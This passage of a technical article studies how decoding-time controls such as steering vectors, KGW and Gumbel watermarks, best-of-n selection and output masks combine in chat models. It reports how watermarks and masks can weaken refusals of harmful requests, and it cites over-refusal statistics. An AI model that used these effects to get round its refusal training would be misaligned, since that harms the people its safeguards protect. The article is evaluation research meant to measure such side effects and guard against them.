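The language and refusal vectors were nearly perpendicular, while the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. Being perpendicular can't be sufficient, since the orthogonalised vectors in the other study still lost much of their effect. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes interference between added vectors as common and proposes a nonlinear method instead.

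Apparent interference between steering vectors can be a side effect of just one of them. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat away from sycophancy and towards warmth. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that expressed each trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
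| Away from sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Towards warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5% | 42.0% to 43.0% |

The warmth vector raises warmth by 4.5 points on its own and by 3.5 points alongside the anti-sycophancy vector, so the two hardly interact on this trait. Warmth is low when both are applied because the anti-sycophancy vector by itself lowers it by 35 points. A developer could have found this by testing that vector alone and measuring warmth.

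Orthogonalising recovered some of the warmth, but the reason is unclear. The method rewrites each activation so that every steering vector has its own coordinate, changes those coordinates, and converts the result back. In the paper's formulas, adding a fixed amount δ to the coordinate of vector u turns the activation x into x + δu, which is ordinary steering, so the gain to 42% probably comes from a change in the amounts added. The version that reached 43% sets each coordinate to a target value, so the amount it adds depends on the activation.

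### A watermark can strengthen or weaken refusals

A watermark biases the choice of tokens so that software can later identify the text as machine-written. One common method, KGW, uses the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then adds δ to every green token's logit. A detector that can reconstruct the division counts the green tokens and computes

z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

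where T is the length of the text and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If a quarter is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones. Finding 90 gives a z of 6.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

The KGW watermark works like guided decoding with a reward unrelated to meaning. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by 7.4. If a model gives 99% probability to a red token that opens a refusal and 1% to a green alternative, the watermark lowers the refusal token's probability to 93%. If the colours are reversed, it raises that probability to 99.9%.

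Another method, the Gumbel watermark, adds noise generated from a secret key to the log probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. Each token's chance of being picked, averaged over all keys, equals its original probability.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested the KGW and Gumbel watermarks on chat models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 3,819 prompts for safety and 680 harmless prompts for over-refusal. Qwen2-7B gave more unsafe responses, by 1.2% with KGW and 3.9% with Gumbel, while its over-refusal fell by 7.0% and 9.1%. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe responses, but its over-refusal rose by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B became less safe with almost no change in over-refusal.

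Watermarking also made most models less truthful, and KGW usually did more damage than Gumbel. Larger models were not reliably protected. In the Qwen2.5 family, KGW affected the safety of larger models less, but Gumbel affected it more. The main tests used a temperature of 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the losses became appreciable above 0.6, so products that sample at low temperatures may lose less.

The researchers attribute the differences between models to their training and internal representations, but the watermark key could also contribute. Chat prompts usually end with the same marker, so a watermark that depends only on the last few tokens may affect the first token of every reply in the same way. Because refusals depend heavily on their opening words, the choice of key could make them more or less likely throughout a test. This might also explain why Gumbel changed the refusal rates at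 all. Repeating the test with several keys would show how much of each shift comes from the model.

Watermarks can also introduce factual errors when the correct answer is in the prompt. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without six kinds of watermark, and all six lowered accuracy. KGW harmed numbers and dates most. In the paper's illustration, the context gives the date as May 12, but the watermarked answer gives it as May 21.

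The watermark can cause such an error directly, by favouring the wrong token, or indirectly, by changing the words before it. To isolate the indirect effect, Ye and colleagues switched the watermark off at the factual tokens. The model's attention weights on the relevant passage still fell, and they fell further for questions answered later in the response. The researchers then exempted factual tokens from the watermark and also increased attention to the evidence. Together, these changes removed about 90% of the loss in accuracy, and the detector still identified 90% of watermarked text at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

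### Selection can repair a reweighting but not a mask

Verma and colleagues undid much of the damage from watermarking by generating two to four watermarked responses and using a reward model to choose the best one, a method called best-of-n. With four responses, truthfulness matched or exceeded that of a single unwatermarked response in all four main models. Unsafe responses and over-refusal also fell. Detection hardly changed. For Llama-3.1-8B with KGW, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed watermarks and false alarms, was 0.937 with one response and with the best of two.

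If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing the better of two responses raises the average reward by 0.56σ, which offsets any watermark that lowers it by less than that. This works only if the score used to choose measures the quality the watermark damaged. Choosing the response with the lowest perplexity instead, meaning the one most predictable to the model, recovered none of the reward lost to KGW and little of the reward lost to Gumbel.

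These results don't show that selection removes the watermark's effect, because the comparison was with a single unwatermarked response. Selection would probably improve unwatermarked responses as well. If it adds 0.56σ to both kinds of response, the watermark's effect is as large as before, and the two controls don't interact.

Selection also required a change to the Gumbel watermark, because the original gives the same response every time for a fixed prompt and key. The modified version samples from the noisy scores instead of picking the highest. With two candidate tokens, this lowers the average probability of a 90% token to about 82%, which flattens the policy somewhat, as a higher temperature would.

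Sampling several responses and selecting the best can offset the damage from reweighting token probabilities, because good responses remain possible. Suppose a watermark lowers the chance of an acceptable response from 95% to 80%. With four samples, at least one will be acceptable 99.8% of the time, and a good scorer will select it.

Drawing several responses can also partly compensate for a mask, provided the mask still allows the right response. In the earlier example, a JSON mask lowered the refusal rate from 92% to 20%, so four draws would contain at least one refusal 59% of the time. But if no field in the schema can hold a refusal, the chance is zero for any number of draws. The developer then has to change the schema, for instance by adding a way to decline.

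### Percentages can hide an interaction

Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, and each of two controls divides its odds of refusing by 10. The *log-odds* are log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of refusing.

| Controls | Refusal rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.9% | 999:1 | 6.9 |
| A only | 99.0% | 99.9:1 | 4.6 |
| B only | 99.0% | 99.9:1 | 4.6 |
| Both | 90.9% | 10:1 | 2.3 |

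Each control subtracts 2.3 from the log-odds whether or not the other is on, so the two don't interact on that scale. They seem to interact strongly in percentage points because each alone lowers the probability by 0.9 points, but together they lower it by 9.

If the model with both controls had refused 98.1% of the requests, the losses of 0.9 points would have added up exactly, and the controls would have seemed not to interact. But adding B to A would have divided the odds of refusal by only 1.9 instead of 10, so A would have blocked most of B's effect. This is hard to see in the percentages because, near 0% or 100%, even a large change in the odds changes the percentage only slightly.

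Real controls can combine in this additive way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength m together with the number N of examples in the prompt, up to 128. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a given persona. This equation described the results:

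log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The constants a, b, γ and α are fitted to the data. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

When the prompt contained many examples, the model gave the persona's answer almost every time, and steering seemed to have no effect. According to the equation, steering still changed the log-odds by as much as it did with fewer examples. When the two answers were about equally likely, a small increase in steering strength (m) or the number of examples (N) could make the model switch from mostly giving one answer to mostly giving the other. A combination of controls can therefore pass a test at one strength and fail at a slightly higher one.

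The equation describes only choices between two answers, and it failed when steering was very strong. Examples in the prompt are not a decoding-time control, so two decoding-time controls might combine differently.

Estimating log-odds also takes more data near the extremes. With 100 prompts, refusal rates of 99.9% and 99.0% are nearly impossible to tell apart, because they would produce an average of 0.1 and 1 non-refusals. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. Evaluators can use thousands of prompts or, for simple answers, calculate the probabilities from the logits, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

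### How to test a stack

A full test of two controls has eight cells: neither control, each alone and both together, on the model before and after the training in question. If L is the log-odds of the trained behaviour, the interaction between the controls in one model is

I = L(both) − L(A only) − L(B only) + L(neither)

Subtracting the untrained model's I from the trained model's shows whether training changed how the controls combine.

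Varying the strengths makes the test larger. If each of two controls can be off or at one of three strengths, there are 16 combinations, or 32 cells across two models. A developer testing one product could start with its full set of controls and remove one at a time, although this won't reveal every interaction.

The test also needs neutral comparisons that resemble each control without its purpose:

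- **Steering:** a random vector of the same length.
- **Watermark:** several different keys.
- **Best-of-n:** a random choice among the n responses.
- **Mask:** the same format requested in the prompt but not enforced.

Evaluators should measure trained behaviors that none of the controls target, including refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness. They should score coherence separately, because an incoherent response can look like a successful refusal or a failure to produce the intended style.

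Few experiments combine different kinds of decoding-time control on one trained model. Most of the experiments described here combine several steering vectors, and the watermark study is the clearest exception. The table shows which combinations the main studies tested.

| Study | Controls | Each alone | Together | Main missing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | Two to four steering vectors | Yes | Yes | Models before chat training |
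| Kang and colleagues | Two or three steering vectors | Yes | Yes | Models before chat training |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Two steering vectors | Yes | Yes | Model before chat training |
| Verma and colleagues | Watermark and best-of-n | Watermark only | Yes | Best-of-n without a watermark, models before safety training |

All four studies used chat-trained models, so they show how controls combine in such models but not whether training changed how they combine. The watermark experiment would be the easiest to complete. The most useful additions would be to test best-of-n without a watermark and to run the same four conditions on a copy of the model without safety training.
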